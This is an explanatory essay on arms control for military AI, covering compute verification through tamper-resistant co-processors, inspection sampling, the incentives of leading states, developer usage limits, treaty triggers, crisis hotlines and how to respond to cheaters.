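American inspectors measured the neutrons that Soviet warheads gave off to distinguish a banned missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) contrast this case with AI in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Experts from either side could repeat the neutron measurement and get the same answer, but no accepted test reveals what harm an AI system might do. Two drones that look identical can run different programs, and an hour after the inspectors leave, a soldier could replace a program that waits for a pilot's approval with one that doesn't.

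AI chips are easier to check because few companies can make the most advanced ones and large data centres are hard to hide. Inspectors could track how much computing power is used. Suppose a data centre runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days, and its owner's declared projects account for 7.5 million. The owner would have to explain the other 1.5 million. But these records would not show what the chips were doing, and a model that designs medicines may use the same amount of computing power as one that designs poisons.

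In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose putting a second processor beside each AI chip inside a sealed enclosure. It could certify what the chip had computed or block work that broke agreed rules, and it would disable itself if someone tampered with it. Rival states could design it together and make each other justify every choice. They could also each supply a processor, and the device would lock if the two gave different results. An international body would monitor the factories and keep a register of chips and data centres.

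Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one finished device in every thousand. If a cheat slipped *n* altered devices into production, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999^*n*. That is 63 per cent for 1,000 devices and more than 99 per cent for 5,000, but only 0.1 per cent for a single device, which might be enough to steal a powerful model. Sampling would therefore deter a state from training a large model in secret far better than it would deter theft, though other checks would add some protection.

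Chips without the extra processor would remain in use for years. If the world's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and every new chip includes the processor from today, about 84 per cent of computing power would have it after two years and 94 per cent after three. The remaining 6 per cent would equal all the computing power in the world today, and better algorithms would let it do more. The rollout has not begun, because nobody has yet built a system that rival states would trust.

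Audits are quicker to arrange. METR's study inside Anthropic took eleven weeks. But Anthropic invited METR and redacted part of the report, and armed forces would probably be much less forthcoming.

### Why a leading state would sign

After meeting President Xi in Washington in September 2026, President Trump said the United States was ahead in AI by at least a year. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had endorsed limiting the pace of AI development that month, but Trump rejected regulation, according to a Homeland Security Newswire digest.

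Whether the leader should refuse a ban depends on how long its lead will last. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new weapon is worth 10 a year to a state that alone has it and leaves each state 5 a year worse off once both have it. Over ten years, a state with an 18-month lead gains 15 and then loses 42.5, so it would be better off with a ban that both sides kept. The ban is worthwhile for the leader only if its lead is shorter than about three years and four months. Forecasts of self-improving AI therefore make agreement harder, because a government that expects its lead to become permanent has no reason to give it up.

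Leading states sign treaties against a weapon when it would help weaker rivals more than it would help them. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 partly because the United States already had nuclear weapons and poorer countries could have copied its germ weapons cheaply. The same reasoning applies to AI that helps small groups make pathogens.

A frightening event can also change a government's mind. Lewis argues that agreements need only a few participants and a shared sense of danger, which the Cuban missile crisis gave Washington and Moscow. Lewis suspects that China might enter talks mainly to slow the United States, since in past arms talks it proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. In August Lewis thought China was unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously. A month later Beijing agreed to a regular dialogue on them, which counts somewhat against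 this view, but the dialogue does not limit any weapon. When Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, they still disagreed about AI chips (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

### Developers' own limits

Companies can adopt limits on military AI much faster than diplomats can, but they can drop them just as fast. In January 2024 OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, each by editing a published policy.

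The large American developers still forbid customers to use their models to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. They differ more over conventional force. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over limits stricter than those in the contracts OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed. One supplier's limits have little effect if the Pentagon can buy a similar model from another.

Terms of use also depend on enforcement. Russian freelancers used Claude to program an autonomous swarm even though Anthropic forbids such work, and a developer cannot withdraw a model that users have already downloaded. Terms of use can provide time to make a law, but they cannot replace one.

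### What governments can prepare in advance

Negotiators could do the slow work of drafting a treaty now and have it take effect only when an agreed trigger is met. Two governments might agree, for example, to open their largest data centres to inspectors within 60 days of AI systems becoming able to complete year-long research projects unaided. Such terms could be easier to agree on before anyone knows who will be ahead.

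The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 shows how quickly a trigger can work. Its members had agreed on a process for restoring UN sanctions that no state could veto. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned 30 days later, though Russia and China disputed their legality. The trigger in the treaty banning all nuclear tests has never been met. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 but cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and several never have. An AI trigger would also need a clear measure and someone to judge whether it had been met, and governments could argue over test scores for months.

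Crisis hotlines are quicker to set up. Washington and Moscow agreed on theirs in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In September 2026, without waiting for an AI crisis, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, which the White House calls "super intelligence" incidents (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

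A hotline helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A call would also be too slow to stop a flash war, so the two sides would have to agree on a pause beforehand and program it into their weapons.

A government can build defences first without any rival's consent. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to biology, covering detection, attribution and response as well as prevention. An attacker has less to gain from releasing a germ if the target would notice it early and has enough masks for its essential workers. Governments can buy masks and monitor sewage long before they could agree on inspections. Missile defences are an exception, because they can frighten a rival into building more weapons.

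AI could also help the people who write and enforce the rules. NTI points out that many delegations to the Biological Weapons Convention have few staff. Software could translate proposals, find contradictions in a draft and suggest compromises overnight. The OPCW's advisers see similar uses for inspectors. But Russia could still have blocked the agenda in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons even if AI had done all the drafting. Faster drafting would help most if governments also met more often.

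### Rules and rule-breakers

Critics of arms control object that limits restrain only the states that obey them. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the ban, and Syria hid chemicals after promising to declare them all.

Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, proposed a standard in the 1980s that meets part of this objection. Inspectors do not have to catch every violation, as long as they catch the militarily significant ones early enough for the other side to respond. A state that hid ten warheads above a limit of 1,550 would gain almost nothing. A treaty also gives other states grounds to punish a violator, which could build the same weapon openly if there were no treaty.

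The objection is stronger for AI, because one hidden software breakthrough could matter a great deal and inspectors might never see it. States that comply therefore need safeguards that the rules allow, such as defensive research and nuclear forces that can survive an attack. The United States kept its nuclear weapons when it gave up biological ones, so the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme did not leave it defenceless.

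With autonomous weapons, a state that follows the rules could keep the same drones as a state that cheats, but require a pilot to approve each attack. If a rival broke the rules, the compliant state could remove that requirement with a software update. It would still be behind in testing and experience, but it would not have to build a new force.
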